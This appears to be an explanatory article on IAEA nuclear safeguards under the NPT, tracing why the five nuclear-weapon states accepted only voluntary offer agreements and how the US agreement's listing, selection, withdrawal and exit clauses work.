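# Voluntary offer agreements: why nuclear-weapon states are barely inspected, and whether AI agreements would spare the leading developers

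## What are nuclear safeguards, and which states must accept them?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to check that nuclear material is where a state says it is and that the state uses it as agreed. Most of this work resembles auditing, with inspectors reading ledgers, counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and looking for broken seals. The main legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every state has joined. States that joined without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and does not require them to accept safeguards. Each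 has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, which lets the IAEA apply safeguards at facilities the state chooses to offer.

### The materials and the plants

A nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. This is usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in a survey of world stocks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Inspectors track these materials because they are much harder to make than the rest of a simple bomb.

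Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce all of these levels, and enriching natural uranium to 4% takes roughly three quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90%.

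Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons, so any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can be used as fuel in a power reactor or in a warhead.

According to the opening of the IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for producing weapon materials. An enrichment plant is legal in any country that keeps its promises. But the plant's design alone won't show what it is for, so someone has to keep checking what goes in and what comes out.

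### The treaty's two classes of state

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, was the last to qualify. India tested in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and most observers believe that Israel also has nuclear weapons. None of the three has joined the treaty, and because of the cutoff date, none could join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the treaty were amended.

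Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI requires every party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though it matters most for the five nuclear-weapon states. It sets no deadline and provides for no inspection.

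Under Article III.1 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each "non-nuclear-weapon State Party" must accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. These must cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. (Source material is chiefly natural and depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.) Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty because the article applies it only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so no clause is needed to exempt them.

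Inspections under Article III are meant to verify that the state is keeping its obligations under the treaty, with a view to preventing diversion to nuclear explosives. Diversion means moving material from declared peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes. A non-nuclear-weapon state that did this would usually breach Article II. The United States, by contrast, could move its civilian plutonium into its warheads without breaching Articles I or II, though its duty under Article VI is a separate question. The five nuclear-weapon states are bound by their promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, but Article III sets up no inspections inside their territory to check it. Its second paragraph bars all parties, including the five, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material involved comes under safeguards.

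Even in the states it binds, Article III.1 covers only peaceful activities. The treaty also bans nuclear explosives, but neither rule covers non-explosive military uses, chiefly submarine reactors. Australia and Brazil both plan to use nuclear material for naval propulsion. According to the IAEA's annual report for 2024, such use requires special arrangements under their safeguards agreements, and the agency was still consulting both governments about them.

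### How a check works

It begins with the operator's own books. A plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships out. The national authority turns those records into reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with the records and the records with the material. At intervals, often once a year, the operator takes stock, and everyone can work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

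Accounting for nuclear material at a power reactor is mostly counting. Fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so measurement error can't explain a missing one. Accounting is harder at plants that handle powders, liquids or gas, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement carries some error. The recorded and measured amounts almost never match exactly, and inspectors have to decide whether the difference is larger than error would explain.

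Measurement error limits what accounting can detect at a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error. That is more than 260 kg of plutonium, enough for dozens of bombs. More frequent balances lower this threshold, but accounting alone will not reveal a small theft at a plant of that size.

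Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. They check the radiation from a container to see whether it holds the material listed on its label, look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel gives off under water, and send samples to laboratories. A seal on a container or hatch shows whether anyone has opened it, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Cameras cover the places material would have to pass through. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing odd, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements without repeating them all. Under the 1965 rules, inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff.

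At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras operating or ready to use at 231 facilities, and it checked about 25,800 seals during the year. It also took 582 samples of nuclear material for accounting and 633 environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, which can carry traces of undeclared work.

The IAEA has one standard for how much missing nuclear material should cause alarm and another for how soon inspectors must notice the loss. The standard for the amount is the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235, since a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. These are working conventions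 that allow for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer could use less. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

The goal for detection time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon component. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium. It is usually three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a state would first have to reprocess, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

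Inspectors missed the one-month goal in Iran after they lost access to nuclear facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. That July, the IAEA sent Iran a letter reminding it of the goal and saying that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Almost a year after the attacks, the IAEA still could not verify 440 kg of this uranium. It had also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken records, seals and camera footage that let inspectors trust an old measurement (IAEA, 2026). Iran had enriched the uranium to as much as 60%, so the stock amounts to about ten significant quantities.

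### Three kinds of agreement

The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. That count excludes North Korea, which has a safeguards agreement but where the IAEA did no safeguards work. The agency carried out 3,155 verification activities that year, spending 14,777 days in the field. The 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards held 240,530 significant quantities of nuclear material, much of it plutonium in spent fuel. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

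Every year the IAEA also publishes a conclusion for each group of states, and the wording depends on the kind of agreement they have. The table gives the conclusions for 2024, taken from the IAEA's summary of that year's safeguards statement.

| Agreement | States | What safeguards cover | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | 75 states: all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. 92 states: declared nuclear material did. 15 states: no conclusion |
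| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Particular material, facilities or equipment | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 (China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States) | Material in facilities that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

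Article III.1 requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that the report is correct and complete. For a long time, the IAEA was much better at checking correctness than completeness. Iraq, a party to the treaty, got around safeguards because inspectors confined themselves to the sites it had declared, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model additional protocol, an optional supplement that gives it more information and wider access, including to places a state has not declared.

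This explains the split in the first row of the table. The 75 states all have an additional protocol, and the IAEA has concluded that they have no hidden material, which is known as the broader conclusion. Another 61 have the protocol but are still being evaluated, and 31 have never brought one into force. For these 92 states, the IAEA's conclusion covers only the material they declared. Responding to the IAEA's report for 2024, the EU (2026) counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation, close to the 2025 figures above. It also noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material at several of Iran's facilities.

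The 15 states without a conclusion still use the original version of the small quantities protocol. States with little or no nuclear material can sign this protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures, and 99 of the 182 had one in operation at the end of 2024. More than half of the states under comprehensive agreements therefore have little or nothing to inspect, so the number of states under safeguards is a poor guide to how much the IAEA inspects. The original version suspended even the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. The IAEA's board replaced that text in 2005, and according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency no longer draws conclusions for states that still use it.

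At the end of 2024, more than 50 years after the treaty took effect, three non-nuclear-weapon parties still had no comprehensive agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, as the EU noted.

Item-specific agreements are older than the treaty and follow the 1965 rules. Typically a supplier will sell a reactor or fuel only if the buyer places it under safeguards. Plutonium that forms in a safeguarded reactor then comes under safeguards too, as does plutonium made elsewhere from safeguarded fuel. The country's other nuclear facilities and material do not. India can therefore have inspectors at one reactor and make weapon material at another without contradicting the IAEA's conclusion for India, which covers only the items under safeguards.

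The voluntary offer agreements grew out of offers that the United States and the United Kingdom made in 1967, during the treaty negotiations. The IAEA's conclusion under these agreements is narrower than under any other kind. It covers only "selected facilities", meaning those the IAEA has picked from the state's list, and it allows for material that the state has "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A nuclear-weapon state could therefore move plutonium from a safeguarded store to a weapons laboratory and, provided it had followed the withdrawal procedure, the IAEA could still issue its usual conclusion. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, finding that this had happened would be grounds for an international crisis. The IAEA draws no conclusion about material outside the selected facilities, including everything in the five weapons programmes.

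## Why were the nuclear-weapon states left out, and why did they then offer inspections?

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT. They co-chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva, and tried to agree on each text before the rest of the committee saw it. West Germany and Japan, which objected strongly to the safeguards article, had no seats on the committee, and France did not take up the seat it had. American diplomats therefore spent much of 1967 going back and forth between the Soviet delegation and their own allies. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a secret history declassified in 2018, records their talks almost day by day.

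### How the article came to bind only one class of state

The first American draft, of August 1965, did not distinguish between nuclear-weapon states and other parties. Every party would "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities, applied by the IAEA or an equivalent body. George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States, calls this wording tentative and vague (Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*). The draft treated all parties alike mainly because it required nothing definite of them. Britain and Italy had wanted weak wording, according to the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, while the US Atomic Energy Commission and its supporters in Congress wanted a binding duty. The first Soviet draft, a month later, had no safeguards article at all.

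Over the next year, the proposed duty to accept safeguards became firmer and was narrowed to states without nuclear weapons. In March 1966 the Soviet Union said it would consider IAEA safeguards for those states. In July the American delegation told the committee that they should be required to accept them. When the two sides exchanged texts that November, both versions applied only to states "not possessing nuclear weapons", and the two sides had moved on to arguing about who would do the inspecting.

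The nuclear-weapon states were left out partly because inspectors would have struggled to check their promise. Counting plutonium and uranium helps show whether a state has kept a promise not to make weapons, but it provides little evidence about the nuclear-weapon states' promise not to pass them on. Bunn illustrates the difficulty by asking how inspectors could have shown, before China's first test in 1964, that the Soviet Union had not secretly given China designs or weapon material.

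That reasoning explains why a treaty might do without inspectors in the weapon states, but not why it couldn't have covered their civilian plants anyway, for the sake of equal treatment. The obstacle was the Soviet Union, which, Bunn recalls, refused inspection even of its peaceful facilities. Timerbaev reports that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, came away from talks in late 1966 with a strong impression that Moscow would accept mandatory safeguards if none applied inside the Soviet Union and if the treaty did not give Western Europe's own inspectorate equal standing with the IAEA. Inspecting Soviet power stations would have done nothing about Moscow's main concern, which a senior Soviet official had told Seaborg in September 1966 was West Germany.

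The Americans cared most about getting a binding safeguards article. In early 1967 they told allies that the treaty offered the only foreseeable chance of worldwide safeguards before many countries had produced large amounts of plutonium. John Pastore, an influential senator on atomic matters, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without safeguards. American officials were much less concerned about inspection of their own civilian plants. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told NATO's council in April that the Soviets were "completely obstinate" about accepting IAEA safeguards, whereas the United States would not find them a hardship.

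Several governments tried to extend safeguards to the nuclear-weapon states. In February 1967 Sweden wanted the same safeguards for the nuclear activities of all states, and India's delegate called it discriminatory to require them only of the non-nuclear powers. West Germany asked for a line in the preamble saying that safeguards should apply to all nuclear activities in all countries. Japan proposed in April that the safeguards article itself cover every state. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Washington rejected the German request because the Soviets would not negotiate on such language. Washington had also hoped to settle the article with Moscow before the draft reached the full committee, expecting that India or Sweden might otherwise block it by demanding that the nuclear powers accept safeguards too. By September Canada was prepared to drop its own objection, reasoning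 that the Soviets would not accept safeguards, provided that the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept them.

### The quarrel over Euratom

A different question, about the existing inspectors of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), held up the treaty for most of 1967. Euratom then had six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. It ran its own safeguards and legally owned the civilian fissionable material in its members' territory. The Netherlands and Belgium broadly supported the treaty, West Germany and Italy had serious doubts, and France intended to stay out.

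The Soviet Union rejected Euratom safeguards as "self-inspection", because they left West Germany's partners to inspect it. Egypt's delegate said the non-aligned countries could never accept IAEA inspectors for themselves while Western Europe had Euratom's. Euratom's five non-nuclear members, however, thought that replacing its system would weaken a working European institution. It would also split the Community, because France counted as a nuclear-weapon state and would have no IAEA inspectors.

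Bunn and Timerbaev worked towards a compromise in unofficial talks, some of them during outings in the mountains near Geneva. Under the compromise, non-nuclear-weapon states would make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". That wording let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. The American idea was that Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Neither delegation had authority to agree to the text, so each reported it to its own capital as the other side's draft.

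The special position of the weapon states complicated the drafting of the treaty. A Soviet text of 1 September 1967 applied to a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities "carried out by it anywhere", which might have covered a German-controlled plant in France. The American delegation thought the Soviets would agree to exclude such plants. But it preferred to change the phrase and advised against stating the exclusion in the treaty because, according to the U.S. Department of State history, this would raise "awkward questions about unsafeguarded activities in nuclear-weapon countries".

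### A complaint about competition

Industrial countries without nuclear weapons expected to compete with American, British and French firms in selling reactors, fuel and nuclear services. They feared they would be at a disadvantage if only their own plants were inspected. Von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* gives the two main worries as extra cost to their nuclear industries and a greater risk of industrial espionage. They also worried that inspections would disrupt their plants, because an operator may have to stop or rearrange work so that inspectors can take inventory.

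West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, raised concerns about espionage with the Americans more than once, and the American ambassador in Bonn expected the Germans to worry especially about East European inspectors. Canada told Washington that it might suffer commercially if it accepted safeguards and its competitors did not. Italian officials argued that France could attract nuclear investment by staying outside the system. According to an IAEA history, West Germany, Japan and Italy had already accepted that they would do without nuclear weapons, but would accept inspection only if they kept exactly the same freedoms as the nuclear powers in civilian work.

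The Americans thought the fears exaggerated. Foster pointed out that a host country could reject inspectors of a particular nationality, and that two men had inspected the Yankee power reactor in the United States in only two days. Vice President Hubert Humphrey told the German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, that most of what a spy might learn was already in the open literature. These points were fair for a power reactor but less reassuring for a plant using a new process, where the layout itself might be worth copying. So the Germans and Japanese pressed for inspectors to follow the flow of nuclear material and stay out of the rest of the facility. The Germans also wanted automatic instruments at key points instead of inspectors.

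Beyond its commercial concerns, West Germany worried about its place in NATO, a future European nuclear force and a treaty that would last indefinitely. Bunn writes that the Germans and Italians also doubted whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. In April 1967 State Department analysts concluded that Bonn might now be trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame, though they had no direct evidence that it had decided to do so. It is hard to tell how much of the stated concern about trade secrets was sincere. Unlike the other objections, though, it was one the United States could do something about without Soviet consent.

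### The offers of December 1967

As a remedy, the US arms control agency proposed on 21 February 1967 that the United States invite the IAEA to inspect American peaceful nuclear activities. The public didn't hear of the proposal until more than nine months later. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy liked the idea, and in March the US government asked Britain to join in.

British officials asked which facilities the United States would exclude from inspection. American officials replied that they would exclude facilities only for military and security reasons, but they also intended to leave out uranium enrichment plants, to avoid spreading the technology. The security exclusion was therefore broad from the start, and it kept inspectors away from one of the two kinds of plant that can produce weapon material, for reasons that had little to do with whether a particular shipment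 was civilian.

American officials told allied governments about the offer privately that spring, saying that the United States would accept safeguards only if others accepted those in the treaty. In April Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote to Brandt that a public announcement would follow once the two co-chairmen had put forward a draft with an effective safeguards article. The co-chairmen put forward identical drafts on 24 August but left the safeguards article blank. By late November the allies still could not agree on the first sentence of that article, and the White House decided to announce the offer without waiting any longer.

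On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that his government was willing to live under any safeguards it requested of others. When safeguards were applied under the treaty, he said, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer two days later. Both governments were offering to share the burden of inspection, which the industrial states had complained about, but neither promised that civilian material would stay in civilian use.

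Italy's president welcomed Johnson's announcement at once, and Brandt saw it as real progress towards "equality and mutuality of controls". But the announcement did not settle the dispute. At NATO's council on 6 December, West Germany still asked for assurances, including that safeguards be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion.

Some American officials were ready to drop mandatory inspection. On 5 December, Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, proposed replacing Article III with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He thought it incongruous for the two superpowers to hold up the treaty over a provision that neither needed for its own security and that added a discriminatory element. The arms control agency replied that without inspection, rivals would go on suspecting each other, as Egypt suspected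 Israel, and that the President had now made a public offer. It also expected that IAEA inspections in Eastern Europe would put pressure on the Soviets to accept inspection themselves. The agency prevailed, and the co-chairmen presented a complete treaty, including Article III, on 18 January 1968.

The State Department's account, published with the treaty text as the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, describes the offers as instrumental in persuading key industrial countries to join the NPT. It cites public statements by West Germany and Japan. The account is probably right, though it comes from the government that made the larger offer, but the ratification dates suggest that the offers were not enough by themselves. Bunn explains that the non-nuclear Euratom members delayed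 ratification as leverage until they had negotiated acceptable inspection rules with the IAEA. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

### The bill, and Australia's answer

The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and the IAEA's board set up a Safeguards Committee to work out what the new agreements should contain. The committee began work in June, with nearly 50 states taking part. The board later asked it to also study how to meet the cost, according to the IAEA (1971).

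The offers made the problem of cost much worse. In March 1967 the Americans had told the British that their joint offer would not unduly overload the IAEA, although in the same month Foster mentioned to the Soviets that the agency had only 12 inspectors. The committee now calculated that the United States and Britain had about as many eligible facilities as there were facilities in all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting every one would have doubled the safeguards budget. Because the IAEA's members share its costs, the states that had demanded equal treatment would have had to help pay for the extra inspections.

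Inspections in the United States would have added little security for the money. Missing plutonium in West Germany could have meant a bomb programme, but the United States already had thousands of bombs, and its offer to accept inspections put no limit on making more.

A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Australia proposed a solution. The IAEA would carry out full inspections only at American and British facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could do less at the other facilities on the two countries' lists. Australia had its own reasons to limit spending. Laurence Corkery, an official in its foreign ministry, hoped for a system that would be "effective, acceptable and economical to operate" (Corkery, in *Submission from Corkery to McMahon*). Italy, Japan and West Germany, three of the governments that had complained most, endorsed the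 plan.

The complaint was about commercial disadvantage, so the facilities that mattered were those with foreign competitors. A German company with a new kind of fuel plant might reasonably object if its American rival was not inspected. Inspecting an ageing American power station that sold electricity to the next town would not help the German company, because the station did not compete with foreign companies. A well-chosen sample was therefore enough to share the commercial burden. Sampling would not have been enough in West Germany or Japan, because a state that wanted to divert material could do it at whichever plant the inspectors skipped.

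Australia and others also wanted some requirements to apply to the eligible facilities that were not routinely inspected. Under a later version of this idea, these facilities would give the IAEA their design details, keep accounts of their nuclear material and submit reports, and inspectors could visit to check the design. This time the IAEA objected, fearing that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore let the agency decide whether to require this of all, some or none of these facilities, and put the arrangement in a separate protocol to the American agreement.

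When the American agreement came before the IAEA's board in September 1976, the director general said that the agency would follow the selection criteria that Australia and the others had proposed and would avoid burdening one American firm while sparing its competitors. The board approved the agreement by consensus. Its preamble states that the purpose was to show non-nuclear-weapon states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and that the IAEA should spend no more than this required. In December 1980 the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible facilities, and early the next year, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the IAEA chose three of them for full safeguards.

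Light inspection was thus part of the design, and the industrial states that had complained in 1967 agreed to it. Their agreement settled only their own complaint, which was commercial. India had wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing material for weapons in return for inspection, and the offers did not require that.

### The other three

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed agreements, over a period of twelve years.

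| State | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | September 1976 | August 1978 |
| United States | November 1977 | December 1980 |
| France | July 1978 | September 1981 |
| Soviet Union | February 1985 | June 1985 |
| China | September 1988 | September 1989 |

Britain joined Euratom in 1973, so Euratom is a party to the British agreement, as it is to the French one. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) describes the British agreement as the means of carrying out the voluntary offer.

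The bargain of 1967 cannot explain the last three offers. By the time France signed, West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified the treaty and no longer needed persuading. France and China did not join the treaty themselves until 1992, years after making their offers. The motives were probably mostly political. A government could show support for safeguards while giving up little, since it would decide which plants or material to offer.

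France had told the United Nations in 1968 that it would not sign the treaty but would behave as if it had. Like the other nuclear powers, it did not want more states to get the bomb. It also had to consider its neighbours. After Britain signed a voluntary offer agreement, France was the only nuclear-weapon state in Euratom without one, which was close to the privilege that German and Italian officials had objected to in 1967.

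The Soviet Union announced in 1982, at a United Nations special session on disarmament, that it would open some of its civilian facilities to the IAEA, presenting this as a gesture of goodwill. The American arms control agency had predicted in 1967 that pressure would eventually persuade Moscow to agree. An agreement was signed 17 years after that prediction, and the offer covered only a few power stations and research reactors.

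China joined the IAEA in 1984 and said the following year that it would put some civilian facilities under safeguards. It was then starting to buy power reactors abroad and wanted nuclear trade with Western countries and Japan. An agreement with the IAEA probably helped reassure suppliers dealing with a country that still refused to sign the NPT.

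## What does a voluntary offer agreement oblige a state to do?

A voluntary offer agreement obliges a nuclear-weapon state to list facilities it is willing to open, let inspectors into the ones the IAEA selects, and account for the nuclear material inside them. The state can still withdraw that material, even for use in weapons. The clauses are easiest to follow in the American agreement, and the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation has published its text and history.

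### From the list to the inspection

In Article 1(a), the United States agrees to let the IAEA apply safeguards to nuclear material in all American facilities, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". This exclusion is broad because the agreement does not define the phrase and the United States alone decides which facilities it covers. Article 1(b) requires the United States to give the IAEA a list of the remaining facilities, but lets it add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

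On a strict reading of Article 1(a), a power station with no connection to defence would have to stay on the list even if inspections became a nuisance. The agreement provides for binding arbitration of most disputes, so the IAEA could in principle contest a removal. But it would probably have to persuade a tribunal that the US government had misjudged American security, and it seems very unlikely to try.

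Under Article 2(b) the IAEA then selects the facilities it wants to inspect. The United States cannot veto the choice, though it could take a facility off the list. The IAEA has a right to apply safeguards at the listed facilities but no duty to, so if it were short of money it could leave an American reactor uninspected for decades without breaking any rule. By contrast, the agency's model for comprehensive agreements, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives it a "right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

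The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants in the United States, describes in *International Safeguards* what happens once the IAEA selects a plant. The NRC notifies the operator, who completes a questionnaire on the plant's layout and the flow of material through it. The IAEA, the NRC and the operator then negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out how safeguards will work at that plant. They try to finish within 90 days, but inspectors may start work before then. The agreement also requires the United States to report all the nuclear material in the plant within 30 days of the end of the month of selection. After that it must report every change in the stock, normally monthly, and the result of each stocktaking.

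Article 3(c) requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures it uses for similar material in similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Less strict inspections would have defeated the commercial purpose of the offer. A selected power reactor can receive up to 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. The IAEA gives a day's notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. It may also make some routine inspections without notice.

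Like non-nuclear-weapon states, the United States can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany those it accepts. Its main worry is that inspectors will learn classified or commercial secrets, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by DTIRP, the Defense Department programme that prepares American sites for treaty inspections. Like the comprehensive model, the agreement lets a government keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read but not remove them.

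### Taking material back

The main difference from a comprehensive agreement is that the state can take its material back out of safeguards. Under Article 12, the United States may move nuclear material from a selected facility to anywhere in the country. If the destination is not on the list, the United States must notify the IAEA in advance, and safeguards end when the material leaves. It does not have to give a reason or wait for consent, and the agreement sets no minimum notice period.

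Article 12 requires no advance notice when the material goes to another facility on the list, even one the IAEA has not selected. But under Article 3(b), safeguards apply only to material in selected facilities. On a literal reading, the United States could send plutonium from a selected store to a listed but unselected one, and from there to a weapons site, without giving advance notice under Article 12. The IAEA would learn of the first shipment from the routine reports and would have no right to follow the second. A government that planned both moves from the start would struggle to claim good faith, but the gap shows how little the agreement governs where material ends up.

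The United States can also delist a whole facility under Article 34, which ends safeguards on everything inside. It normally notifies the IAEA in advance, giving the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the material in the facility. It may delist the facility without advance notice "in exceptional circumstances", which the agreement again does not define.

Other agreements can limit these rights. Some nuclear material in the United States was already under IAEA safeguards because of earlier agreements. Article 22 provides for suspending those safeguards, but the United States must keep an equivalent amount and type of material under safeguards through the voluntary offer. In August 1981 the IAEA selected a disused government research reactor whose stock of plutonium satisfied an older obligation covering two kilograms. The United States could have withdrawn that plutonium only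 if it replaced it with other plutonium.

### What a clean finding means

Inspectors in the United States and in a non-nuclear-weapon state use the same instruments to look for different things. Under paragraph 28 of the comprehensive model, safeguards should detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", and deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Article 28 of the American agreement aims only to detect "withdrawal, other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and does not mention weapons or deterrence.

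Suppose a store holds 500 kg of plutonium at the start of the year. The state notifies the IAEA that it is withdrawing 100 kg and sends it to a warhead factory. Inspectors later measure 400 kg in the store. In the United States, the IAEA would find nothing wrong, because the stock matches the accounts and the state gave notice. In Japan, the same removal would be a diversion of more than 12 significant quantities. If inspectors found only 390 kg, the missing 10 kg would be a problem in either country, because it is more than one significant quantity.

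Under the American agreement, the purpose of a removal therefore does not affect whether it is a breach. The United States could send plutonium to a bomb plant if it gave notice, but it would breach the agreement by sending uranium without notice to an unlisted laboratory that makes medical isotopes. In Japan, the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a weapon, because an unexplained loss is serious enough.

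A clean finding in a nuclear-weapon state still has some value. It means that the operator's accounts agreed with independent measurements, that inspectors found no sign of a large unannounced removal of material, and that the plant underwent the same measurements and interruptions as its foreign competitors. But it gives no assurance that the material will stay in civilian use, even at the plant the inspectors visited. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 March 1983 vol 38 cc404-5W* (1983), the British government acknowledged to Parliament that its agreement was "not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence use.

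### Breach and exit

If the United States broke the agreement, for example by refusing access or removing material without the required notice, Article 18 would apply. The IAEA's board would first have to determine that the United States had failed to comply, and could then call on it to correct the failure. If the United States did not do so within a reasonable time, the board could report it to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly, and could also suspend American rights in the agency.

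The comprehensive model has a lower threshold for reporting a state. The board may do so as soon as it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted. A non-nuclear-weapon state that keeps inspectors away can therefore be reported to the Security Council even if nobody has shown that it misused material. The five nuclear-weapon states all have a veto there. They are also unlikely to commit a serious breach, because a nuclear-weapon state that wants material for weapons can give notice and withdraw it.

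The American agreement stays in force as long as the United States is a party to the NPT, unless one side ends it under Article 26. That article lets either side ask for changes to keep the agreement serving its original purpose. If they cannot agree on any, either may end the agreement on six months' notice. A comprehensive agreement has no such provision, so a non-nuclear-weapon state has to leave the NPT to end its agreement.

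### Facilities that only report

The protocol to the American agreement sets lighter duties for listed facilities outside full safeguards, as Australia and others had wanted. The United States must provide design information, keep accounts and submit reports for these facilities. IAEA inspectors may visit with a week's notice to check the design, but they make no routine inspections, so they do not regularly measure the material to verify the reports.

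The arrangement is useful when a fuel plant under the protocol ships uranium to a plant under full safeguards, because the IAEA can compare the sender's figures with measurements at the receiving end. The agency can also move a plant from one regime to the other without restarting the paperwork. By the end of 1984, every commercial plant in the United States that made fuel for power reactors had come under full safeguards or the protocol.

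### The Portsmouth centrifuge plant

The Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio went through the whole procedure in two years. The US Department of Energy owned the plant and hoped to enrich uranium there for power reactors. In 1967 American officials had intended to keep enrichment plants out of the offer, but in July 1983 the United States added Portsmouth to its list without any clause obliging it to.

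The IAEA selected the Portsmouth plant in August. The plant met both criteria that Australia and other states had proposed, because it had an advanced design and was entering a market with foreign competitors. The British, Dutch and German company Urenco was already selling uranium enriched in centrifuges, so Portsmouth was the kind of American rival that West Germany had wanted inspected. The agreement then gave the United States until the end of September to send the initial report, and the two sides had about 90 days to settle the detailed arrangements.

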